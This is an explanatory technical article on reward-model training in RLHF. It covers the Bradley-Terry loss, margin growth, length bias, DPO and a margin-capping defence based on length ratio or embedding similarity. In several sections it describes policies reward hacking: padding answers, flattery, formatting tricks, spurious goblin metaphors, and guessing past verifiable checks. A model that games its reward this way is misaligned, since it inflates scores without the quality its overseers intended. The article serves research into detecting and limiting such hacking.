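# Length and similarity constraints in reward-model training as a defence against reward hacking

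## How reward models are trained from comparisons, and how they are exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, tone or clarity. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a single score, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. The score only approximates what people value, so a language model trained hard enough to raise it will often produce answers that score higher without being better, which researchers call reward hacking.

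One proposed defence against reward hacking adds a rule to the reward model's training. The rule is set in advance and takes into account how much the two answers in a pair differ in length or meaning. Whether it can help depends on details of the ordinary training procedure, especially how the loss handles the gap between the two answers' scores.

### From comparison pairs to a policy

The process begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. To make a comparison pair, developers collect two answers to one prompt, and an annotator (a person or another language model) marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of an answer into one number (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In this section, r(x, y) denotes that number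 for answer y to prompt x.

Training needs a link between scores and choices, and the standard link is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It puts the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b at σ(m). Here m = r(x, a) − r(x, b) is the margin, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If a is the chosen answer, the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

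−ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Only the margin enters. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score has no meaning on its own.

Next comes the language model under training, called the policy and written π. It generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards the higher scores. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy π₀, serves as an anchor. The algorithm maximizes

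average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln π(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, and its unit is the nat. The weight β sets the price of drifting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. In practice the score usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty falls on every token.

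### Why the margin never stops growing

The loss shrinks as the margin m grows, but it stays above zero at any finite margin. The size of each training update on a pair is proportional to the gradient weight, 1 − σ(m).

| Margin | Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | Gradient weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.047 | 0.049 |
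| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

At a margin of 6 the prediction is almost certain, but the loss still pushes the two scores apart, though about a hundred times more weakly than at a margin of 1. The size of the final margin therefore depends on how long training lasts. In the simplest case, where gradient descent can move a single margin freely from zero, the margin grows more and more slowly but never stops growing. The time it needs to reach m is proportional to m + e^m − 1, so a margin of 3 takes about eight times as long as a margin of 1, and a margin of 6 about 150 times as long.

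If 100 annotators judged the same pair of responses and 73 of them preferred the same one, the loss summed over their verdicts would be lowest at a margin of about 1 between the two scores. But preference datasets commonly hold only one verdict per pair, and the loss on a single verdict keeps falling as the margin grows. In practice, the scores are limited because all pairs share the same model weights, so widening the margin on one pair may worsen the fit on another, and because developers stop training early. Most train for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert.

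Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* that the ordinary loss doesn't limit the margin between two answers' scores, so the margin can be wide even when the answers hardly differ. Their method caps the margin according to the answers' length ratio or embedding similarity.

The loss has no term that refers directly to the texts of the answers. Suppose the answers in one pair differ by a comma, while in another pair one answer solves the problem and the other refuses to try. If the difference between the two reward scores is the same in both pairs, the pairs have the same loss and the same gradient weight. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), a paper on role-playing dialogue, points out that the real gap between chosen and rejected answers varies a good deal from pair to pair, and warns that ignoring this variation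 can lead to overfitting, particularly on noisy data.

The gradient weight may make matters worse for close pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as a built-in emphasis on hard examples, since the weight is large when the two scores are similar and approaches 1 when the model has the order badly wrong. Two nearly identical answers start with nearly identical scores, so they keep a weight of about 0.5 until the model learns a feature that separates them. The loss weights the pair the same way whether that feature is an accident of wording, an annotator's mistake, or the one word that makes an answer correct, though in the last case a developer would want the emphasis.

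### What the size of the scores does to the policy

A wide margin would do little harm if only the ranking of answers mattered. With a drift penalty, it isn't only the ranking that matters. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a known form, which Lambert derives step by step:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer's original probability gets multiplied by e^(r/β), so the odds between two answers shift by a factor of e^(m/β). With β = 1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by 2.7. A margin of 3 multiplies them by 20, and a margin of 6 by about 400.

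Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c changes the exponent in the optimal policy from r/β to c·r/β, which has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair identically, and so have the same accuracy on any ranking test, but still train different policies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the reference policy could produce. Inflating the scores moves the policy in the same direction.

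The Bradley-Terry loss encourages score inflation. Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all of its scores lowers the loss on every pair without changing any ranking. Incorrectly ranked pairs limit this inflation, because doubling the scores raises their loss.

However, developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) points out, and this cancels a uniform change of scale. The equivalence also applies to the best possible policy, but actual training may take a different path and stop short of it. For example, resetting the penalty's reference policy to the current policy k times should in theory act like dividing β by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the two matched on the learned reward in experiments, but that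 resetting led to a significantly higher true reward.

If a reward model's scores are simply too large, a developer can raise β. Uneven inflation is harder to correct. When the model gives a trivial difference the same margin as an important one, no choice of β will reduce the first margin's effect without also reducing the second's. The case for constraints that vary from pair to pair therefore has to rest on this unevenness.

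### Reward hacking, length bias and the gold reward

Suppose a user asks what year the Berlin Wall fell. One answer gives the year in a sentence. Another gives the year and adds three unrequested paragraphs on the Cold War. The reward model scores the short answer at 1.0 and the long one at 2.5, because the longer answer usually won in its training pairs. This tendency to score longer answers higher regardless of quality is called length bias. A policy trained against these scores will learn to add paragraphs, which raises its reward by 1.5. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises the learned reward without improving the quality that the reward is meant to measure.

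To detect this, a researcher needs another measure of quality, usually a gold reward, which is the score of a stronger judge that the policy never trains against. If the gold judge gives the short answer 1.0 and the long one 0.4, the learned reward has risen while the gold reward has fallen. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) defines reward hacking as this divergence. That definition is slightly narrower than the one above, which also covers a policy whose quality does not change.

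In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiment of this kind. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparison pairs in place of human annotators. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized answers against them. The gold score, which is the score given by the 6-billion-parameter model, rose at first and later declined. Changing the drift penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, scaling up all of a reward model's scores by the same factor moves the policy further from its starting point but doesn't change the gold score it gets at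 each distance. Improving the gold score at a given distance requires a reward model with different relative scores.

Length bias starts from a reasonable preference. A longer answer contains more information and so is more likely to include what the annotator was looking for, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. But a comparison pair records only which answer won, not why. If many winning answers share a feature such as high detail or a polite tone, the reward model may give that feature more weight on all prompts, including those where it is irrelevant, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). It is easier for a policy to write more than to reason better. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes verbosity, flattery and formatting tricks as exploitation of surface features, which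 it calls the most common form of reward hacking.

The rewarded feature can be as small as a type of metaphor, as a recent case at OpenAI shows. The company's *Where the goblins came from* explains that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors because it had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal scored answers with creature words above otherwise similar answers without them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Later training spread these mentions to other modes. Length is a harder case than goblins because longer answers are sometimes better.

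### Best-of-N selection

A policy can exploit a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N answers from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The method is a convenient test of a reward model, since it needs no reinforcement learning and its divergence from the reference policy follows from a formula that Gao and colleagues use:

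KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy can be derived from how answers rank. Let F be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. If ties are negligible, the probability that this answer scores highest among n samples is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by n·F^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winning answers. Since the average of ln F over those answers is −1/n, the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n. This is about 5 nats for n = 402, 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

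Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling a reward model has no effect on it, as Gao and colleagues note. If a constraint on the margin improves best-of-N results, it must therefore have changed which answers rank highest, because a reduction in scale alone cannot account for the gain. In their experiments, reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization, so a divergence of 5 nats does not represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

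### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, does away with the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the margin becomes

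m = β ln( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) − β ln( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) ).

DPO puts this margin into the Bradley-Terry loss, −ln σ(m), and trains the policy directly on the comparison pairs. The implicit reward, β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the reference policy.

The loss has the same shape as before, so the margin again has no upper limit, but widening it now means changing the policy's own probabilities. With β = 0.1, a margin of 3 requires the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion. The margin can widen even as the chosen answer becomes less likely. Lambert reports that training often lowers the probability of both answers, with the rejected one falling further, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that appear in no training pair.

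### Where learned rewards are still in use

Preference tuning is one of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training, according to Lambert's book, which is current to September 2026. The other two are instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. Much of the later training of reasoning models now uses such rewards. Learned rewards are still used for tasks that have no automatic check, and Lambert gives the example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish.

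DPO is still widely used for such tasks, including in leading models, because it is simple to run, although Lambert finds that reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better. Many of the comparison pairs now come from AI judges. Some of these judges have a length bias, which enters the data before any reward model trains on it.

Verifiable rewards can be hacked in a different way. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer ignores the reasoning, so a model can guess, or invent a justification afterwards. But a pass-or-fail check has no margin to inflate and no pair of answers whose lengths or meanings a rule could compare. Length and similarity constraints therefore apply to preference training, whether it uses a separate reward model or DPO.

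## Measuring length and similarity in the training pairs

A length or similarity constraint makes sense only if the reward model's errors are related to length or similarity. Datasets differ a good deal in this respect, and a developer can check before changing the loss. Comparing lengths requires only the answer texts. The developer can then train a reward model without the constraint and see how its scores vary with length. Measuring similarity also requires an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, and the choice of encoder affects the result more than one might expect.

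### Length ratio and direction

The length ratio of answers a and b is

length ratio = min(length of a, length of b) / max(length of a, length of b).

A pair of answers with 200 and 400 words has a length ratio of 0.5, and so does a pair with 10 and 20 words. Length can be measured in words, characters or tokens. The developer should count only the text that the reward model receives, since training code often truncates long answers.

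The length ratio is the same whichever answer was chosen, so a dataset in which the longer answer always wins can have exactly the same ratios as one in which it always loses. To record whether the longer answer won, a developer can use ln(chosen length / rejected length), which is +0.69 when a 400-word answer beats a 200-word one and −0.69 when it loses. Raising e to minus the absolute value of this number gives the length ratio.

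The simplest measure of whether chosen answers tend to be longer is the share of pairs in which they are. The average difference in length is a poor substitute. If the chosen answer is 10 words shorter in three pairs and 50 words longer in a fourth, it is 5 words longer on average but longer in only a quarter of the pairs. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset were on average 2.87 words, or 16 characters, longer than rejected ones. Some answers in that dataset are almost 11,000 characters long, so a few extreme pairs could account for much of the difference.

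*PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training dataset, gives a fuller audit. A reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its chosen answers were 7.5% longer on average than the rejected ones. It picked the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the roughly 20% expected if length had nothing to do with the choice, so longer answers had a modest advantage.

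It is hard to guess from how developers built the pairs whether the chosen or rejected answers are longer. One recipe takes the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a small one. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, this recipe produced longer chosen answers because larger models write more. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the paper the recipe comes from, the chosen answers were generally shorter, perhaps because the weakest models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

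A high share of longer winners doesn't prove a bias either. Some prompts explicitly ask for long, detailed answers, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with worse results on safety-critical criteria. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a separate judgement of quality for at least a sample of pairs.

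### Reward and length, pooled and within prompts

The share of pairs in which the longer answer wins describes the labels, but the policy trains against the reward model's scores, so the next step is to measure how those scores vary with length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found strong correlations between score and length in reward models trained on three datasets: long-form question answering, technical answers from StackExchange, and machine-generated pairs. The paper also sorted the policy's answers into 20-token length buckets before and after reinforcement learning. On two of the datasets, scores within a bucket barely improved, and most of the gain in reward came from a shift to longer answers.

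A single correlation over all the data can mislead, however. Here is an invented example with two prompts and three answers to each.

| Prompt | Shortest answer | Middle answer | Longest answer | Correlation within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia | 10 words, score 2 | 20 words, score 1 | 30 words, score 0 | −1 |
| Explain how a bill becomes law | 110 words, score 6 | 120 words, score 5 | 130 words, score 4 | −1 |

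For both prompts, the reward model prefers the shorter answer every time. But the correlation over all six answers is +0.85, because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher scores. The pooled covariance splits into two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance of the prompt averages.

In the example this is 93.3 = −6.7 + 100. A developer who looked only at the pooled figure would penalise length in a model that already favours short answers too much.

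The part that comes from the prompt averages is also partly arbitrary. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that training leaves each prompt's overall level of scores free, because only margins enter the Bradley-Terry loss. Subtracting 4 from all three scores for the second prompt would lower the pooled correlation from +0.85 to −0.16 without changing any margin. The best policy would also stay the same, because the normalizing term Z(x) absorbs any constant that depends only on the prompt.

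The effect is large in real reward models. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, sampled 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and scored them with five reward models. The correlation between reward and length averaged 0.316 in absolute size when pooled across prompts, but 0.103 within prompts. Within prompts, four of the models tended to score longer answers higher, while the fifth, from the Allen Institute for AI, had a slightly negative correlation of −0.061. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a pooled correlation of +0.369 for what appears to be the same model on a different benchmark. The two figures come from different answers and different correlation coefficients, so the size of the gap means little, but their opposite signs would lead a developer to make opposite corrections.

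The within-prompt correlation also depends on the prompts. When Lamparth and colleagues switched from general instructions to school mathematics problems, the correlation for the oldest of the five models rose from 0.168 to 0.297, and that for one of the newer models fell from 0.088 to −0.024. The measurement should therefore use prompts like those on which the policy will train. The difference between pooled and within-prompt correlations also matters when judging a fix, since Lamparth and colleagues found that one published length correction nearly removed the pooled correlation but left a stronger one within prompts in several models.

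Most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt. Two points always lie on a line, so the correlation between length and score within a pair is +1 if the longer answer scores higher and −1 if it scores lower. If the longer answer scores higher in 60% of pairs, the average correlation is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The average ignores how large the differences are, so it helps to plot the difference in score against the difference in length as well. Sampling a few dozen answers per prompt from the reference policy is better still, because best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning choose among answers like these.

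Pooled scores are useful when developers filter training data by keeping the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, because differences between prompts are then informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average for its prompt, estimated on separately generated answers, and kept the top 30%. For six open reward models, the average helpfulness of the kept answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The pooled correlation may therefore be the right one for data filtering even when it is misleading about policy training.

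### Angular similarity and the choice of encoder

Length says nothing about content. For that, Zhou and colleagues use BERT-base, an encoder from 2018. They give it the prompt followed by one answer and take the vector at the marker token that opens BERT's input. They do the same for the other answer, compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and convert it:

angular similarity = 1 − arccos(cosine) / π.

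With a cosine of 0.95, the angle is 0.318 radians, or about 18 degrees. Dividing by π gives 0.10, and subtracting that from 1 gives an angular similarity of about 0.90. A cosine of 0 becomes 0.5, and a cosine of −1 becomes 0. The conversion also spreads out values near the top of the scale. Going from a cosine of 0.99 to 0.999 raises the angular similarity from 0.955 to 0.986, more than three times the change in the cosine. This is useful because both inputs normally contain the same prompt, which makes the vectors more similar whatever the answers contain.

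BERT accepts at most 512 tokens. Zhou and colleagues cut longer inputs from the left, which removes the start of the prompt first. This suits their summarization data, where the answers are short, but it suits long answers less well. The answers in PIKA run to about 1,300 tokens, so BERT would receive none of the prompt and less than half of each answer, and an error in an answer's opening paragraphs would not affect the similarity.

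A different encoder can score the same pairs on a very different scale. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.117 between the chosen and rejected answers in the Tülu 3 preference data, measured with an OpenAI embedding model, which would be an angular similarity of 0.54. A threshold such as 0.9 is therefore meaningful only for a specific encoder. Ranking the pairs by similarity and looking at the closest tenth avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues also suggest ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, as an alternative for summaries.

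The most useful way to view the similarities is a scatter plot of each pair's similarity against its margin under the ordinary reward model. Zhou and colleagues plotted their dialogue data this way and found pairs with high similarity and wide margins, which are the pairs a cap is meant to affect. If a developer's own data has few such pairs, a cap based on similarity will have little effect.

### Distance inside the reward model

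A reward model already contains an encoder. Its score layer takes the vector h at the last token of an answer and computes r = w · h + b, where w and b are learned weights. The margin between two answers is then w · (h_a − h_b), which cannot exceed the norm of w times the distance between the two vectors. This representation distance measures how far the reward model separates the answers, and it takes almost no extra compute because ordinary scoring already produces both vectors. However, it has no fixed range, and its typical size drifts during training.

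In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the two answers in each comparison pair in RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Answers were closest together in the reasoning pairs, many of which are programs, and much further apart in the safety and chat pairs. This makes sense because in a typical safety pair one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so almost every sentence differs, while the answers in a coding pair may be the same program except for one mistake.

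A rule that treats close pairs differently will in practice treat tasks differently. A developer should compute similarity and distance separately for each task category, since an overall average mixes pairs that may need opposite treatment. Representation distance and cosine similarity aren't interchangeable. When Xie and colleagues replaced the distance with cosine similarity in their training method, its accuracy fell.

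### What similarity misses

Suppose two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational differ by only one word, so almost any encoder will place them close together. The correct proof has "p² is even, so p is even", and the incorrect one has "p² is even, so p is odd". A third proof that makes the correct argument in different words and a different order may be further from the first proof than the incorrect one is.

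Xie and colleagues give examples from RewardBench. In one pair, both programs are meant to find the largest prime factor of a number n. The correct program checks whether each candidate factor j is prime, while the wrong one checks n instead. The programs differ by one letter and have a length ratio of exactly 1. In another pair, the wrong program returns the grade "E+" where the task asks for "E".

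They give two reasons why the answers in a pair may be similar. The answers may be near-duplicates with an uninformative label, or they may differ in a small detail that decides which one is right. They expect decisive differences to be more common in the datasets they trained on, because people had curated most of those pairs and the training data excluded pairs with identical ratings. They infer this from how the data was made, and near-duplicates could well be more common in a less carefully filtered dataset.

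Sentence embeddings don't reliably separate the two cases. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) used five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine, each with three closely worded variants that contained a conceptual error. The embeddings grouped each correct statement with its own flawed variants rather than with the other correct statements. In a biomedical test, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found that a reference answer and its negation remained highly similar. These tests are small, but a larger one in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It examined 913 errors of an embedding model tuned to predict people's preferences, and an AI judge attributed 61% of the errors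 to surface similarity.

Training an encoder on facts may not solve the problem. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes an encoder trained to place texts together only if they state the same facts. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the gap in cosine similarity between pairs where one sentence follows from the other and pairs that contradict each other shrank from 0.224 to 0.085. The encoder lowers similarity for missing details as well as false ones, and a sentence that follows from another often leaves something out. It would also lower the similarity between a correct short answer and a correct long one.

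*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trains an encoder that is more promising for this purpose. Training pulls together the embeddings of two correct answers to the same question and pushes apart those of a correct and an incorrect answer. The encoder also groups incorrect answers that make the same claim, which suggests that it has learned whether answers agree, not just whether they are correct. Such an encoder should place paraphrases close together and answers with subtle errors far from correct ones, as a cap would require. It is unclear whether this holds for long proofs or programs.

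A developer can test any encoder with a few hundred triples, each containing a correct answer, a paraphrase of it and a copy with one error. The score is the share of triples in which the paraphrase lies closer to the correct answer than the flawed copy does. A score near 50% is no better than guessing, and the Carnot result suggests that some encoders would score lower. *Evaluating NLP Embedding Models for Handling Science-Specific Symbolic Expressions in Student Texts* (2025) ran a similar test on formulas and their descriptions in words, and found clear differences between encoders.

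### From measurements to a constraint

Whichever similarity score is used, someone still needs to read some of the pairs. A reader who doesn't know which answer was preferred can read 100 of the closest pairs in each task category and note whether the difference matters and which answer is better. With 100 pairs, the estimated share of trivial differences is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Comparing the reader's choices with the labels also shows how often the labels on close pairs are wrong.

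| What the measurements show | What to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers usually win and score higher within prompts, but readers don't find them better | A correction for length itself | The length ratio ignores direction, and a cap based on it is loosest where lengths differ most |
| Reward rises with length in the pooled data but not within prompts | No length constraint | Policy training compares answers to the same prompt |
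| Close pairs have wide margins, and readers find mostly trivial differences or unreliable labels | A cap based on embedding similarity | The margins are wider than the differences justify |
| The same, and pairs of similar length are usually also similar in content | A cap based on length ratio | It needs no encoder and picks out roughly the same pairs |
| Close pairs often contain one decisive error, as in code or mathematics | More weight or a larger required margin for close pairs | A cap would hold down margins that ought to be wide |
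| Trivial and decisive differences are both common among close pairs | Separate rules for each task, or an encoder that passes the paraphrase test | One rule based on ordinary similarity would treat both kinds alike |

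## Capping the margin by length ratio or embedding similarity

The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores in a pair apart no matter how similar the answers are. In their prior-constraints reward model (PCRM), Zhou and colleagues add a second term that pulls the scores back together when the margin exceeds a limit for that pair. They calculate the limit before training from the answers' length ratio or embedding similarity. This needs no extra work from annotators, unlike Llama 2, the closest earlier method the paper cites, which required people to grade the size of each preference.

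### The loss and where the margin settles

Let m be the margin, as before, and let Δ* be the cap for the pair. The PCRM loss is

−ln σ(m) − ln σ(Δ* − m).

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second has the same shape but increases with m. It is close to zero when m is far below Δ* and grows almost linearly when m is far above Δ*.

The formula comes from one reading of the Bradley-Terry model, in which an annotator perceives the gap between two answers as m plus random noise. The noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one). The annotator picks the first answer if the perceived gap is above zero, which happens with probability σ(m). The perceived gap falls below Δ* with probability σ(Δ* − m). Zhou and colleagues want the gap to be both above zero and below Δ*, so they multiply the two probabilities and take the negative logarithm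 of the product.

To see where the margin ends up, differentiate the loss with respect to m:

slope = σ(m − Δ*) − σ(−m).

The term σ(−m) equals 1 − σ(m), the gradient weight of the ordinary loss, and it pushes the scores apart. The new term σ(m − Δ*) pulls them together. The two cancel when m − Δ* = −m, so

m = Δ*/2.

The slope of the loss increases with m everywhere, so this is the only minimum. If training can move the margin freely, a pair with a cap of 5 will therefore settle at 2.5, and the loss already pushes a margin of 3 down. This makes "cap" a slightly misleading word, so it helps to call Δ*/2 the resting margin.

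The table gives the net push on a pair under the ordinary loss and under two caps. A positive push widens the margin and a negative push narrows it.

| Margin | Ordinary loss | Cap of 4.99 | Cap of 14.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.401 | 0.391 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.251 | 0.269 |
| 2.5 | 0.076 | −0.001 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.253 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.731 | 0.002 |

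The cap makes almost no difference early in training but can matter a great deal later. With a cap of 4.99, a correctly ranked pair at a margin of 6 gets a stronger push than a pair that the model ranks wrongly by half a point, whose weight is about 0.62. Setting caps very low may therefore narrow margins but make the rankings less accurate. Zhou and colleagues expect the same conflict under extreme constraints.

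The derivation has an obvious gap. Multiplying two probabilities is only valid if the events are independent, and these two depend on the same noise. The exact probability that the perceived gap lies between 0 and Δ* is σ(m) − σ(m − Δ*). But this turns out to be the product multiplied by a constant:

σ(m) − σ(m − Δ*) = (1 − e^(−Δ*)) · σ(m) · σ(Δ* − m).

The factor in front depends only on the cap, which stays fixed during training. For a cap of 4.99, the factor is 0.993. Taking logarithms turns the factor into a constant added to the loss, which does not change the gradient or the resting margin. The shortcut is therefore harmless unless training also adjusts the caps, because the factor then affects the gradient.

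A weaker point in the derivation is that it treats the second event, a gap smaller than Δ*, as if someone had observed it. Annotators reported only which answer they preferred. The second term in the loss is the developer's assumption, so the result depends on how sensible the caps are.

### From similarity to a cap

Zhou and colleagues compute the cap as

Δ* = β1 / (Sim + β2) + β3,

where Sim is either the length ratio or the angular similarity of the two answers, and the three β values are constants that the developer chooses. (They have nothing to do with the β that prices the policy's drift.) For the length ratio they use β1 = 10, β2 = 0.001 and β3 = −5. For embedding similarity they use 20, 0.001 and −15.

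| Sim | Cap from length ratio | Resting margin | Cap from embeddings | Resting margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.99 | 2.5 | 4.98 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 5.52 | 2.8 | 6.03 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.10 | 3.0 | 7.20 | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 8.32 | 4.2 | 11.63 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 14.96 | 7.5 | 24.92 | 12.5 |

When Sim is 1, the cap is almost exactly β1 + β3, which is 5 in both settings. β1 also controls how quickly the cap rises as the answers become less alike. Near Sim = 1, each 0.01 drop in similarity raises the cap by about 0.1 when β1 is 10 and about 0.2 when it is 20. β2 only prevents division by zero.

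The length-ratio cap has almost no effect on pairs whose lengths differ by a factor of two or more. Their resting margin is 7.5 or higher, and under the ordinary loss a margin that moves freely takes about 650 times as long to reach 7.5 as to reach 1. Training will normally stop long before the margin gets that high. So the cap acts on pairs of similar length and leaves most of the reward for length in place.

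The embedding cap has a different limitation, which is that most pairs get nearly the same cap. In Zhou and colleagues' plots for both tasks, the similarities run from 0.9 to 1, which corresponds to caps between 4.98 and 7.20 and resting margins between 2.5 and 3.6. A single cap of 6 for every pair would differ from the formula's value by at most about 1.2 anywhere in that range.

### What the cap allows for near-identical answers

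With the published settings, PCRM gives two answers that differ by a comma a resting margin of about 2.5, not close to zero as one might expect. At that margin, the reward model predicts the annotator's choice with 92% confidence. In the formula for the best policy with a drift penalty of 1, a margin of 2.5 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by 12.

Label smoothing, an older technique, gives the same result for these pairs. It trains the model as though a small share of the labels were wrong. With a share of 7.6%, the ordinary loss also has its minimum at a margin of about 2.5. PCRM also varies the confidence limit from pair to pair. For the limit on near-identical answers to fall to about 62%, which corresponds to a resting margin of 0.5, β1 + β3 would have to be about 1.

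The cap also does little where annotators disagree. With the earlier 100 annotators who split 73 to 27, adding a cap of 4.99 to every verdict moves the best-fitting margin only from 0.99 to 0.94. If the verdicts split evenly, the margin is zero with or without the cap. The cap therefore matters mainly for pairs with a single label, or with labels that all agree, where the reward model has found a feature that lets it keep widening the margin. That feature may be spurious, which is the case Zhou and colleagues have in mind, but the cap also limits the margin when the feature is a real error, such as the wrong variable in a program.

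The cap applies only to pairs in the training data. The reward model scores each of the policy's new answers separately, without a cap. Suppose a policy lengthens an answer from 81 words to 90 and then to 100, and the reward model has learned to prefer the longer version each time. Each step has a length ratio of 0.9 and a resting margin of 3.0, so two steps could raise the reward by about 6.1. If the 81-word and 100-word answers were a training pair, their resting margin would be 3.7. The three targets can't all hold. Most preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, so they rarely contain the pair that would reveal the conflict, and a policy may be able to gain the permitted margin several times.

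### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Zhou and colleagues tested PCRM on dialogue and summarization. For dialogue, they trained the reward model on 10,000 comparison pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. For summarization, they used 92,900 comparison pairs from OpenAI's TL;DR data, which consists of Reddit posts and summaries. They started each reward model from a language model trained to follow instructions, but don't state which one. They trained for three passes through the data, saved the model after each pass and kept the one that did best on validation pairs.

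Each task had five reward models: one trained with the ordinary loss, two with the margin capped by length ratio or embedding similarity, and two controls. One control used the same cap for every pair, and the other used random caps. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 54.93 | 72.20 |
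| Random caps | 54.13 | 71.70 |
| One fixed cap | 54.40 | 71.70 |
| Length-ratio caps | 55.87 | 72.50 |
| Embedding caps | 56.53 | 72.60 |

The two versions of PCRM score highest in both columns, but the gaps are very small. The dialogue accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 750 pairs. If that is the right size, embedding caps got 12 more pairs right than the ordinary loss, and length-ratio caps got 7 more. The standard error of each accuracy would then be about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than either gain.

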